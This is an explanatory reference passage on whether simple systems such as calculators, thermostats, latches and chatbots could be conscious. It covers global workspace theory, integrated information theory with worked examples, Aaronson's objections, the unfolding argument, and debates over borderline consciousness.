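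It is less clear that the difference matters for experience. Yeast maintains itself and apparently feels nothing, so being alive isn't enough. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but every one also has DNA, so this pattern alone doesn't show that being alive is necessary. Seth offers a reason to connect life with experience, and it is a good one for hunger or fear, which are about the state of the body. It is harder to see why an experience of blue should depend on metabolism.

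### A workspace of four neurons

The theories of Baars and Lamme seemed to exclude calculators because calculators lack most of what the theories require. But in 2007, Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner argued that a handful of neurons can meet the conditions set by most theories of consciousness, so either such a network is conscious or the conditions are incomplete. Doerig and colleagues made this small-network argument one of their tests for theories of consciousness in 2020. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a blog post about their paper, a dozen or so neurons would be enough for many theories, taken literally.

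For global workspace theory, Doerig and colleagues proposed a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent core. One way to build it needs only four neurons:

1. One peripheral neuron responds to light and the other to sound. These are the specialised processors.
2. Each sends signals to its own neuron in the core. The two core neurons suppress each other, so the one with the stronger signal wins. This is the competition.
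3. The winner also excites itself, so it goes on firing after the light or sound has stopped. This is a very small ignition.
4. It sends signals back to both peripheral neurons, so each receives the result. This is the broadcast.

The core resembles a common kind of latch in a calculator, in which two gates suppress each other just as the core neurons do. A register for eight decimal digits needs 32 latches. An engineer could give each latch a broadcast by adding wires from its gates back to the circuits that feed it. It would be strange if an ordinary calculator had no experience but adding a few wires gave it 32 experiences, one for each latch.

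### What the theories can say in reply

A theorist can accept the conclusion and say that the four neurons have a very slight experience. Lamme did so for his own theory in 2006, and supporters of integrated information theory do so too. Supporters of global workspace theory generally don't. If they did, they would have to explain how the experience of a small workspace differs from that of a large one. They would also need a rule for choosing between workspaces that overlap or lie inside one another, which Albantakis says the theory lacks. Without such a rule, the brain of the woman who hears her name might also contain thousands of smaller conscious subjects. Albantakis has identified a real gap, though her criticism also supports integrated information theory, which she works on and which does have such a rule.

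Others would say that four neurons are too few. Albantakis objects that a minimum size or level of complexity is arbitrary if it explains nothing further, and that it is unscientific to add one merely to avoid an uncomfortable result. There would be evidence for a minimum, at least in people, if anaesthetists found that patients always lost consciousness when the number of brain areas sharing a signal fell below a certain level. But the anaesthetists would have to rely largely on what patients said or did, which also takes many brain areas, so they might have found the minimum for responding rather than for consciousness.

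A third reply is to narrow the theory. On what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the "cautious" interpretation, global workspace theory is only the claim that a widespread broadcast is enough for consciousness in healthy adult humans. The four neurons are then no longer a problem, but the theory also no longer applies to calculators, so nobody can use it to show that calculators have no experience. Restricting the theory to biological material would be less drastic, but it wouldn't deal with the example, because four living neurons in a dish are biological material.

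The best reply is to state the theory's conditions for consciousness more fully. Dehaene and his colleagues said in 1998 that their own simple model didn't fully describe a conscious workspace. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, who has worked on the theory since 2001, welcomed Doerig and colleagues' tests and argues that the theory can answer the small-network argument (Naccache 2020). Albantakis finds that the theory still has no clear set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have tried to make the workspace mathematically precise with their Conscious Turing Machine. Its processors communicate in an inner language, Brainish, which the Blums consider a key part of the feeling of consciousness but haven't yet worked out in detail.

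Albantakis points out that any exact set of conditions will have some simplest system that meets it. Adding conditions therefore can't eliminate the problem, although it can make the simplest conscious system much larger than four neurons. If each added condition explained something about human experience, a theorist would have good grounds for accepting that the simplest system meeting them all was conscious, even if it was an insect or a machine. Doerig and colleagues set a similar standard when they discuss a six-neuron network that reproduces binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see first one and then the other. They deny that the network is a model of consciousness, because a theory of consciousness has to explain much more than rivalry.

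### Khadangi's causal liability

Khadangi tries to exclude thermostats from having experience without setting a minimum size. The proposal starts from the fact that animals have to live with the results of what they do. A dog that misjudges a jump and hurts its leg will have a limp when it next jumps. Khadangi calls this causal liability. It requires a continuous physical process that itself selects between alternatives, and whose earlier responses affect its later ones. The consequences must also stay with that process instead of passing to a replacement. Khadangi conjectures that anything meeting these conditions has at least a minimal kind of experience, and that nothing else does.

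A thermostat changes the temperature it later detects, which Khadangi admits is a kind of feedback. But its switching doesn't have to change the organisation that produces its later switching, and an identical unit could replace the thermostat without interrupting any accumulated internal history. Khadangi refuses to add a complexity threshold without independent evidence for one and, to the argument's credit, accepts the odd result that a bacterium has minimal experience if it meets the conditions. Khadangi also rejects the idea that only living things can be conscious, so a machine of the right kind could be conscious.

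More systems may meet the conditions than Khadangi intends, though. The conditions allow the effect of an earlier response to be brief and to consist only of something held in working memory. After a calculator works out 2 + 3 = 5, pressing + 1 = gives 6 because the 5 is still in a register, so its earlier result affects a later one. Khadangi could answer that the user makes all the choices, but McCarthy's thermostat has no user telling it when to switch. Between its two switching temperatures, it leaves the heating as it last set it.

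The fact that one thermostat could replace another also does little to show that thermostats have no experience. Khadangi says a spare copy of a system doesn't affect its status unless the copy actually takes over, and most thermostats stay on the same wall for years.

### Scores for a thermostat and a chatbot

Some researchers, unsure which theory is right, combine many of them into a single estimate. Chandaria and colleagues did this in September 2026, mainly to assess AI systems. They use 37 signs of consciousness, called indicators, at five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. Evidence about the indicators gives a probability that the system has, at each level, the organisation that experience would require. The overall probability is an average of the five, weighted by how likely each level is to be the one that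 matters:

*P*(conscious) = Σ *P*(level *i* is the one that matters) × *P*(the right organisation is present at level *i*).

"With considerable charity", they credit a thermostat with two indicators, appropriately scaled responses and some sort of homeostatic regulation. Its estimated probability of being conscious rounds to 0.000, even when they give more weight to behaviour and computation, or to the organism and its environment. Their results for language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. A calculator would presumably score no higher than a thermostat, since it doesn't regulate anything.

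The thermostat's number is so low because each missing indicator multiplies the odds by something less than 1. If each of the 35 missing indicators only halved the odds, ignoring the five levels, a thermostat that began at even odds would end at about one in 34 billion. The two indicators it does have would raise this a little.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the missing indicators are separate pieces of evidence. A thermostat's missing indicators partly repeat the same evidence, like the copies in Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A thing with no model of the world must also lack a model of itself. Seven of the missing indicators, including metacognition and a self-model, also appear twice, once as computation and once as physical structure.

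More importantly, Chandaria and colleagues used the thermostat to check that their method gives a believable answer in an easy case, not to discover whether a thermostat is conscious. They stipulated which indicators it has. They also checked the opposite case, a healthy human, who has all 37 indicators and scores 1.000. If the thermostat had scored 0.4, they would presumably have suspected the method. Chalmers could fairly say that this check assumes what he was questioning.

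The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran a similar check on its Digital Consciousness Model using ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA picked out keywords in what people typed and used fixed scripts to turn them into questions like those a psychotherapist might ask. Some people responded to it as though it understood them, so it is a good test of whether a method gives too much weight to conversation.

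The model uses more than 200 indicators and 13 views of what consciousness depends on. Its builders gave every system a one-in-six starting probability of being conscious, a figure they chose for illustration.

| System | Probability after the evidence, with all 13 views weighted equally |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.47 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 |

The human score is low because the model leaves out what people know about themselves from the inside. Its builders warn against taking any of the probabilities literally and trust the comparisons more. They filled in ELIZA's indicators themselves, as they did for humans, because they thought the answers were uncontroversial.

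ELIZA's score fell on all 13 views. Its highest was 0.03, on a view that considers only recurrent processing, where humans reached 0.6. This is slightly better evidence than the thermostat's score, because views that disagree sharply about chickens and language models agree about a very simple program. But the two schemes support each other less than they seem to, because Chandaria and colleagues took their figures for how strongly each indicator counts from the Digital Consciousness Model.

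The result also depends on how probable one thought it was that ELIZA is conscious before considering the evidence. The model's builders estimate that ELIZA's indicators are about a twentieth as likely if it is conscious as if it isn't. Someone who started at even odds would therefore end at a probability of about 5 per cent, and someone who started at one in a million would end at about one in 20 million.

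## Integrated information theory applied to simple circuits

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, provides a way to calculate whether a circuit with only a few gates has any experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* credits the theory to Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, who proposed it in 2004. He and his colleagues have revised the mathematics several times since.

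In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi imagines a person and a photodiode, a light sensor even simpler than a calculator, facing a screen that turns on and off. The person says "light" or "dark", and the photodiode beeps when the screen lights up. Both can tell the difference, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi explains this by arguing that she rules out far more possibilities. The photodiode has two possible states, so it generates only one bit of information. When the person sees a lit screen, her brain also rules out a blue screen, a chequered one and every frame of every film.

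Tononi also requires a system's information to be integrated, which means that the system does something as a whole that its separated parts would not do. *Qualia*, a 2009 paper by David Balduzzi and Tononi, gives the example of a camera chip with a million photodiodes. The chip has 2 to the power of a million possible states, but its information isn't integrated because the photodiodes don't affect one another. If you sawed them apart, each would respond to light just as before.

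### From experience to Φ

Most scientists who study consciousness start with the brain or with behaviour. Tononi and his colleagues start with experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it. The current version of the theory is in Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which a journal published in 2023. It lists five properties that every experience is supposed to have. When a woman wakes up and sees a white wall, her bed and her body, her experience is:

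- intrinsic, because it exists for her and not for an observer;
- specific, because it is this experience and not another;
- unitary, because she doesn't see the left half of the room separately from the right half;
- definite, because it includes the wall in front of her but not the one behind her;
- structured, because it contains different things in relation to one another, such as her body on the bed.

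The theorists then look for a physical counterpart to each property. For example, because experience is unitary, they require the parts of a conscious system to interact in a way that can't be reduced to the workings of separate groups. They call this step an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. Someone could agree that experience is unitary and still doubt that its physical basis must be unitary too.

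For a circuit, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a set of gates and note their current state. Work out from the wiring how far that state determines the set's next state, and how far it shows what the previous state must have been.
2. Divide the set into groups and cut the connections between them, in one direction or in both. To cut a connection, replace its signal with random noise.
3. Measure how much the cut weakens the set's hold on its own past and future, and take the smaller of the two losses.
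4. Try every possible cut and find the weakest point, where a cut does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could break. The loss at that point is the set's score.
5. Compare the score with those of all overlapping sets. Only the set with the highest score counts as conscious, and the theorists call it a complex.

The fifth step can exclude a larger system in favour of a smaller one. In one example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a network of three units scores 0.13, but two of its units score 0.17 by themselves. According to the theory, the pair has an experience and the three together do not. Chalmers had no such rule for choosing between overlapping candidates.

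The theory uses this score, written φₛ, to determine which sets of parts are conscious. A separate total, Φ, measures how much experience a complex has by adding up the causes and effects that its parts, alone and in combination, have within it. In the 2014 version, a single quantity called Φ served both purposes. The number of possible cuts and combinations grows so quickly that nobody can do the full calculation for more than a few units, let alone for a complete calculator or a brain.

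### Two circuits worked by hand

Two units, A and B, can each be 0 or 1. In the one-way circuit, A gets its value from outside and B copies A. In the loop, A and B copy each other. In both circuits, A starts at 1 and B at 0, and the outside signal to the one-way circuit stays at 1. At the next step, A and B are both 1 in the one-way circuit, while in the loop A is 0 and B is 1.

For effects, the loss is *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*), where *p* is the probability of that next state in the intact circuit and *q* is its probability after the cut. Here *p* is 1 because both circuits are deterministic. If you cut the loop's connection from B to A, A copies a random digit and matches its intact next state only half the time, so *q* is ½ and the loss is log₂ 2 = 1. If you cut both connections, *q* is ¼ and the loss is 2.

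| Cut | Loss in the one-way circuit | Loss in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 | 1 |
| From B to A | 0 | 1 |
| Both directions | 1 | 2 |

In the one-way circuit, B has no effect on A, so cutting that direction changes nothing. The loss at the weakest point, and therefore for the whole circuit, is zero. Every cut to the loop causes some loss, so the loop counts as one system. The calculation for causes gives the loop the same losses.

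All three cuts do equal damage relative to the number of connections they could break. In a tie, the 2023 version of the theory uses the largest loss, so the loop's score is 2. These figures follow from the published formulas but are not published results.

### The minimally conscious photodiode

In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) conclude that a photodiode made of a detector and a memory element is conscious, though minimally. The detector has three inputs, two from light and one from the memory, and it switches on if at least two of them are on. It then switches on the memory, which makes the detector more sensitive to light at the next step. The detector and the memory therefore affect each other, and Oizumi and colleagues calculate a Φ of 1 for the pair.

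They describe the pair's experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". It isn't an experience of light, because nothing in the pair distinguishes light from anything else. A temperature sensor with the same internal connections would have exactly the same experience. They also describe a photodiode with no connection from its output back to its detector, like the one-way circuit above. It has no experience, so the theory doesn't imply that every photodiode is conscious.

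The published value of 1 is for a photodiode with exactly one of its light inputs on. The detector then switches on if and only if the memory is on, so each copies the other, as in the loop. If both light inputs stay on, the detector is always on, and if both stay off, it is always off. Either way, the memory no longer affects the detector, so the score should fall to zero. Oizumi and colleagues don't mention this, but it seems to follow from their rules that the photodiode has its tiny experience only when exactly one light input is on.

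The value of 1 doesn't carry over to the 2023 version, which measures the losses differently. Under the newer formulas, the photodiode in half-light scores 2, the same as the loop, so it is still a complex. The 2023 version also includes examples of complexes with only two units, and some with one, which the theorists call monads. It therefore gives no reason to think that a system this small can't be conscious.

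### The adder and the latch

Oizumi and colleagues show that no feed-forward circuit can be a complex, however many parts it has. They don't discuss calculators, but their result applies to the three-column adder described at the start of this reference. No carry returns to the ones column, so a cut that blocks only signals from the other columns to that one loses nothing. The adder as a whole therefore scores zero, as would an adder with a million columns. For the same reason, the twos and fours columns together score zero, as do the gates within each column.

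A latch is different because it contains a loop. In a common type, each of its two gates outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0. While the latch is storing a digit, its control inputs are both 0, so each gate outputs the opposite of the other's output. This matches the loop in which A and B copy each other, except that one gate's digits are swapped. Swapping digits doesn't change how much a cut loses, so a latch should also score 2 by the 2023 formulas. When a control input changes to 1 to store a new digit, it forces one gate to 0 whatever the other gate does. The loop then has no effect, and the score is zero.

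If a calculator stores an eight-digit number in 32 latches, the theory seems to imply that it contains 32 separate, extremely simple experiences, none of them about numbers. They would presumably be the same whether the display showed 5 or 8, because Oizumi and colleagues found that the photodiode's experience was the same in all four states. They would also continue while nobody was using the calculator. According to the theory, a system needs only the power to affect itself, so it can have an experience while nothing in it changes, contrary to Brette's view.

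If integrated information theory is right, the part of a calculator that adds has no experience, and the parts that do have experience only store digits.

This is less certain for real calculators. When someone adds several numbers in a row, each total goes from the adder to a register and back, forming a much longer loop. If a set of elements that included this loop had more integrated information than a single latch, the latches inside it would no longer count separately, and the adder's gates would be part of a conscious system. The set seems unlikely to have that much, because the loop runs through a few narrow connections that are easy to cut.

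The other complication is that the adder's score of zero comes from its circuit diagram, in which signals travel only one way. The electrons in its transistors repel one another, so at that scale influence runs in both directions. In principle, the theory requires calculating the score at every scale and counting only the scale with the highest score, but nobody has done this for a real adder.

### Searle on the photodiode

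In January 2013 Searle reviewed a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of Tononi's main collaborators, in The New York Review of Books. He repeated the objection he had made to Chalmers, that information exists only for observers. Koch and Tononi replied that March, in an exchange titled "Can a Photodiode Be Conscious?". They said that Searle meant information in the ordinary sense, whereas integrated information consists of differences that a system makes to itself.

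The latch supports their reply. The two engineers who read the same voltages in opposite ways would still calculate the same score, because it depends only on how the gates affect each other. Searle could ask who decided to treat a gate as a single part with two states, but the theory requires the engineers to use whichever parts and states give the highest score. This answers the charge that the information depends on an observer, but it gives no reason to think that a system with such information feels anything.

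Searle also thought the theory led to panpsychism, and objected that consciousness can't be spread thinly over the universe, because one subject's experience has to end somewhere and another's begin. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) agree with panpsychists that experience is a basic property and that some very simple systems may have a little of it. But they deny that consciousness is everywhere, and their rule that only the highest-scoring set counts provides the kind of boundary Searle wanted.

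### Counting coins and simulating a network

Because the theory assesses a machine by its internal connections, two machines that do the same job can get different results. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* illustrates this with three circuits, each made of three units, for a tollgate that opens after eight coins. All three circuits respond to coins in the same way and go through a matching cycle of eight internal states. But the units form a complex with a Φ of 21.01 in one circuit and only 3.64 in another. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the circuit as a whole scores zero and splits into three tiny complexes. Carries in an ordinary binary counter also run only one way, so the counter as a whole would presumably score zero too.

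*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a very small computer that simulates another system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computer works. The simulated system has four units and forms a single complex, while the computer has 117 units. The computer keeps the current values of the four simulated units in data registers and stores a table that gives the next state for every possible state. A selector circuit looks up the right entry, and a clock then lets the registers change. The computer takes eight steps to simulate each step of the original system, but it goes through the same sequence of states for as long as both keep running.

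The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers replaced the four-unit system with one that followed a different rule, the four-unit system's structure changed a great deal, while the computer's stayed much the same. Treating groups of gates as single units didn't reproduce the original four-unit system's structure either.

The reason is that the four units in the original system affect one another directly, while the registers that stand for them in the computer are connected only through the shared table and selector. The theory's result depends on those connections, so it is the same whatever the computer is simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate all of a person's behaviour, and possibly every neuron in her brain, without having her experience.

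This result shows what the theory implies but is not evidence that the theory is true. A functionalist, who thinks that what a system does determines whether it is conscious, could take the result as a reason to reject the theory. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls the theory a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism.

The theory doesn't require living tissue, and Marshall and colleagues leave open whether a machine could be conscious if its parts were connected more like neurons. A calculator is unlikely to be such a machine, because its registers, clock and stored instructions make it more like their 117-unit computer than like a brain.

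### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that some simple circuits have far too much Φ for Φ to measure consciousness. His main example in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* is a system that treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at a series of points. Changing one coefficient changes almost every value, so you can't divide the system into two parts that hardly affect each other. This property makes the calculation useful for correcting errors on CDs and DVDs, and Aaronson calculates that it also gives a version of the system a Φ equal to half the information it contains. With about a hundred trillion numbers, its Φ would be higher than any plausible figure for a human brain.

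Aaronson argues that Φ need not fall again when each gate connects to only a few others, as in a real circuit. He cites error-correcting codes that mix information almost as thoroughly even though each output depends on only a few inputs.

Another objection is that a decoder through which signals run straight from input to output would score zero, just as an adder does. Aaronson avoids this objection by assuming that the system's outputs become its next inputs. This assumption is fair in an argument about the theory, but it means that an ordinary DVD player isn't necessarily a counterexample.

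Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi sent him a 14-page reply accepting that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious, even if it were only a flat square grid. Aaronson calculates that the grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates, whereas the Φ of a single line of gates stays tiny however long the line is. With 10,000 gates, a square would have a Φ of around 100 and a line would have almost none, although neither would do anything that looks intelligent.

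Tononi compared Aaronson's reliance on common sense with the old certainty that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson replied that we can know what a word like "consciousness" means only from clear cases. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would throw the thermometer away instead of believing it.

Aaronson is right that a theory can't overturn all the clear cases, but it can overturn some. A metal bench feels colder than a wooden one in the same shade, and people who said it was colder were wrong. They accepted the correction because thermometer readings matched their own judgments about almost everything else, and because physicists could explain the mistake, since metal draws heat from the hand faster. To make a similar case for the grid, Tononi would have to show that his theory is right about cases people can check, and explain why a conscious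 grid seems so absurd.

Tononi offers the brain as a case that people can check. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex only 16 billion, yet people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious, while people who lose the cortex don't. The theory explains this, because the modules of the cerebellum work largely independently and so have little integrated information. Aaronson objects that if Tononi rejects common sense as evidence that the grid is unconscious, nobody can be sure that the cerebellum is unconscious either. It might have a rich experience of its own that the patient knows nothing about.

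Part of this objection has an answer. The theory requires only that the cerebellum adds little to the patient's own experience, and patients can report that. Oizumi and colleagues allow that other systems in the brain may be conscious "on the side", and suggest that this may happen in experiments where people seem to judge the meaning of things they can't consciously see. But this answer weakens the evidence, because no patient's report could show whether a separate system like the grid has an experience.

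Tononi also argues that even a blank wall looks structured. You see a surface of places, each to the left or right of others, near them or far from them, and he thinks that only something arranged like a grid could have that experience. Aaronson answers that a rope also looks structured, with its points in order from one end to the other, and yet according to the theory, a line of gates has no experience. If Tononi is right about the wall, he may have explained why parts of the visual brain are arranged in grids, but it wouldn't follow that a grid with no brain around it sees anything.

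### The unfolding argument

In a 2019 paper, *The unfolding argument*, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog argued that no experiment could support a theory like Tononi's, because a circuit without loops can copy the behaviour of a circuit with loops. For example, an engineer could replace a latch that holds a digit for four steps with a row of four gates that each pass the digit to the next. The digit still comes out at the right moment, but the row has no feedback.

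Oizumi and colleagues had already published an example. They compared a circuit that has loops and a Φ of 0.76 with a much larger feed-forward circuit that gives the same outputs for at least four steps, whatever the inputs. By their own theory, the circuit with loops is conscious and the feed-forward one is not. The unfolding argument turns this into a dilemma:

1. Scientists find out whether people are conscious of something from what they say and do.
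2. For any system with feedback, there could be a feed-forward system that says and does the same things.
3. According to the theory, only the system with feedback is conscious.
4. So if reports are good evidence of experience, the feed-forward system's reports count against the theory. If they aren't, experiments that rely on reports can't support it.

Tononi and his colleagues accept that behaviour doesn't settle whether something is conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the example of a camera that turns to follow a dot. A person following the dot with her eyes also sees the space around it, and nothing in the camera could account for that experience of space. Marshall and colleagues propose testing the theory first on healthy adults, whose reports we have good reason to trust, and only then extending it to animals and machines.

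This answer is reasonable for experiments on people, because nobody has a feed-forward brain. Similarly, doctors rely on a patient's description of her pain, although an actor could describe the same pain without feeling it.

The unfolding argument is more damaging when the theory is applied to calculators. A rival theory that required both feedback and a living brain would fit every experiment on people as well as Tononi's does, but would imply that a latch feels nothing. Further experiments on people would not help, so anyone choosing between the two theories would have to appeal to simplicity or to the five properties of experience. Albantakis, who works on Tononi's theory, describes the unfolding argument as still under debate.

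### More than one value

Jake Hanson and Sara Walker have argued that the procedure for calculating Φ often doesn't give a single answer. It repeatedly requires finding the largest or smallest of several quantities, and when two tie, Φ can depend on which one you choose. Aaronson had already encountered the same problem with the definition he used. Every way of dividing his polynomial system tied for weakest, so its Φ was undefined until he altered the system.

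This can happen in the simplest circuits, such as the loop of A and B. Its three cuts tie, and its score would be 1 if the rule selected the smallest loss instead of the largest. The 2023 version has rules for ties like this one, but *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists how to treat them properly among its open questions.

For a latch, the choice of convention doesn't matter much, because both possible values of Φ, 1 and 2, are above zero. But if a circuit's possible values included zero, the theory wouldn't settle whether the circuit was conscious. If Φ is supposed to be the amount of experience a thing really has, its value can't depend on a convention.

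### Tests on people

The theory's best-known practical success is a test for consciousness in patients who can't respond. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. In a conscious person the response is complex and involves many areas, while under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep it is simpler or stays near the site of the pulse. Marshall and colleagues consider this one of the most accurate clinical markers of consciousness and say that the theory predicted it. But the test doesn't measure Φ, and they acknowledge that supporters of many newer theories also claim to explain the result. They say that existing shortcuts for estimating Φ aren't reliable enough to test the theory.

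In the Cogitate project, supporters of Tononi's integrated information theory and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The results, from 256 people, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and contradicted an important prediction of each theory. Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person looked at something, and the researchers didn't find this. They did find activity there that lasted as long as the picture was shown, which was closer to what the theory predicted.

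Researchers also disagree about whether the theory is scientific. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites the critics' paper, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, and *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, a reply by Tononi and his colleagues.

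## Whether consciousness comes in degrees or is all or nothing

Under integrated information theory, a system's score can be large, tiny or exactly zero. One thing can therefore be more conscious than another, and there is still a sharp line between having some experience and having none. This can sound contradictory, because people use "consciousness comes in degrees" for three different claims:

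- One conscious being can be more conscious than another.
- Some beings are borderline cases, which neither clearly have experience nor clearly lack it.
- Everything has at least a little experience.

Consciousness might come in degrees, it might have borderline cases, and everything might have some of it, but none of these claims implies the others. A lamp with a dimmer can be bright or faint, and it can also be definitely off. In the same way, people might be more conscious than fish while calculators aren't conscious at all. There can also be borderline cases without degrees. Nobody who is married is more married than anyone else, but halfway through a wedding there may be no fact about whether the couple is married yet. And every stone, fish and calculator has some mass, but none is a borderline case of having it.

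Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues on his blog The Splintered Mind (2021) that a drowsy person is not a borderline case of consciousness. If she is having confused experiences, she is definitely having experiences. In a borderline case, it wouldn't be quite right to say either that she was having confused experiences or that she wasn't. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* draws the same distinction. A patient can be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but it is definitely like something to be partly awake.

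### A light that is on or off

You can imagine a snail that feels something or one that feels nothing, but it is much harder to imagine one in between, because a snail with even the faintest sensation has experience. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares experience to a light, which is still definitely a light when it is dim. The comparison allows for degrees of brightness, so it supports only the claim that consciousness has no borderline cases.

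The philosopher Michael Antony turned this intuition into an argument in papers from 2006 and 2008. He says that to understand a vague word fully, you must be able to imagine a series of cases that gradually change until the word applies. You can do this for "bald" by picturing men with less and less hair, but he thinks nothing corresponds to the hair for "conscious". You can't rank creatures by how close they are to having a point of view, since anything with a point of view is already conscious. You could rank them by the complexity of their brains, but brains aren't part of what "conscious" means, since people who believe in immaterial souls also use the word and neuroscientists understand them.

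Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, reaches the same conclusion in another way:

1. If something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show a fully competent speaker why. For example, "5 feet 10 inches" shows why a man is borderline tall in a room of ordinary European men.
2. No physical description could do this for "conscious". Whatever the description, you can conceive of a zombie that fits it, which in philosophy means a creature physically just like a conscious one but without any experience.
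3. Describing what it is like to fall asleep, or to hear a sound fade away, can't do it either. Each such description is consistent with a sharp cut-off somewhere along the way.
4. So nothing is a borderline case of "conscious".

Simon doesn't deny that experiences vary in intensity, or that it can be vague whether a feeling is a pain or a tickle. He also allows that competent speakers may not know enough to recognise a borderline case. A glass containing three parts water and one part of another liquid that looks the same may be a borderline glass of water, though only a chemist could tell.

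A materialist, who thinks experience is a physical process, could say the same about consciousness. On this view, once scientists find the process, a creature in which it is only half formed will be a borderline case. Simon answers that our use of the word "water" already ties it to whatever stuff chemists find in rivers and taps, but nothing in our use of "conscious" ties it to any physical description. Whether he is right depends on why zombies seem conceivable. If they seem conceivable only because nobody yet understands how brains produce experience, a better theory might make them inconceivable, and Simon's argument would fail.

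The philosopher Michael Tye once accepted borderline cases of consciousness, according to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In a 2021 book he argued that consciousness presents a paradox. If it is a matter of how a brain is arranged, it must be vague, because arrangements change by small steps. But nobody can conceive of a borderline case, so it must be sharp. Tye could find no sharp starting point in the history of animals, so he proposed that all matter has a basic property, consciousness*, which has no borderline cases. An animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged roughly as global workspace theory describes.

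On Tye's view, the silicon in a calculator has consciousness*, but the calculator isn't conscious because its parts aren't arranged in the right way. Tye therefore doesn't have to say that particles feel anything. But it can be vague whether an animal's brain has the right arrangement, so a snail could still be a borderline case of consciousness. Tye introduced consciousness* because such cases seemed inconceivable, yet his theory implies that they can exist.

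### Schwitzgebel's four options

People who accept borderline cases of consciousness, including Dennett and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, usually start from biology. Every animal differs only slightly from its parents. If consciousness had a sharp beginning, at some point in evolution a mother who had never felt anything gave birth to a daughter who did, though their brains were almost identical.

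Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, gives the most systematic version of this argument:

1. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things, or there are borderline cases.
2. Some things are conscious.
3. Some things aren't conscious.
4. There is no sharp line.
5. So there are borderline cases.

The list of options is logically complete. Some philosophers think even "bald" has a sharp boundary, at an exact number of hairs that nobody could discover. Schwitzgebel tells them to ask instead whether "conscious" is like "green" or like an electron's being in its lowest orbital, where the states are separate with nothing in between.

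Schwitzgebel also thinks that people who say nothing is conscious, or that everything is, face the same problem. Someone who says that nothing is conscious usually objects to a philosopher's idea of consciousness as something private and non-physical. She will still want a word for the difference between a person with toothache and a person under deep anaesthetic, and that word will have either a sharp boundary or a vague one. A panpsychist has to say which collections of particles are conscious. If every collection is conscious, however scattered, then the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has about 10⁷⁹ digits. If only some collections are conscious, the boundary between them and the rest must be either sharp or vague.

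The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that there is no sharp line. Schwitzgebel defends this claim by examining the leading theories. If an animal is conscious because its brain broadcasts information widely, we can ask how widely and for how long. If it is conscious because it can learn flexibly, we can ask how flexibly. None of these theories gives a reason for experience to begin at one exact amount of broadcasting or flexibility. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* adds that a signal could set off a partial ignition that reaches only some processors.

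### Freezing water and a single penny

Consciousness might start suddenly even if its basis in the brain grows by small steps, just as water cools gradually but then turns to ice. Schwitzgebel replies that water doesn't freeze in an instant, and that there are intermediate states if you look closely enough. Anyone who says borderline consciousness is impossible must deny that it could last even a millisecond.

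He then presents a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that you can cut a block from it or rest a coin on it. If experience began in the same way, we should find many abilities and brain processes changing together whenever someone became conscious. This happens when people wake up, but waking isn't the start of experience, because people dream. They report dreams from both main kinds of sleep, and patients are sometimes conscious under general anaesthesia, where different brain networks change at different times. There is also no sign of a moment when a fetus suddenly acquires many new abilities, and the abilities of animals form something close to a continuum.

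The other possibility is that experience starts suddenly while almost nothing else changes. Consciousness would then make little difference to what an animal does or remembers. It would also be very hard to detect, since scientists look for it in behaviour, reports and brain activity. Schwitzgebel finds these consequences unacceptable, though a dualist might accept them.

Another possible view is that experience starts suddenly but in a very small amount. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because a person with one penny can buy hardly more than a person with nothing but still definitely has money. On this view, we shouldn't expect anyone to notice when an animal first acquires experience, because the amount is so small.

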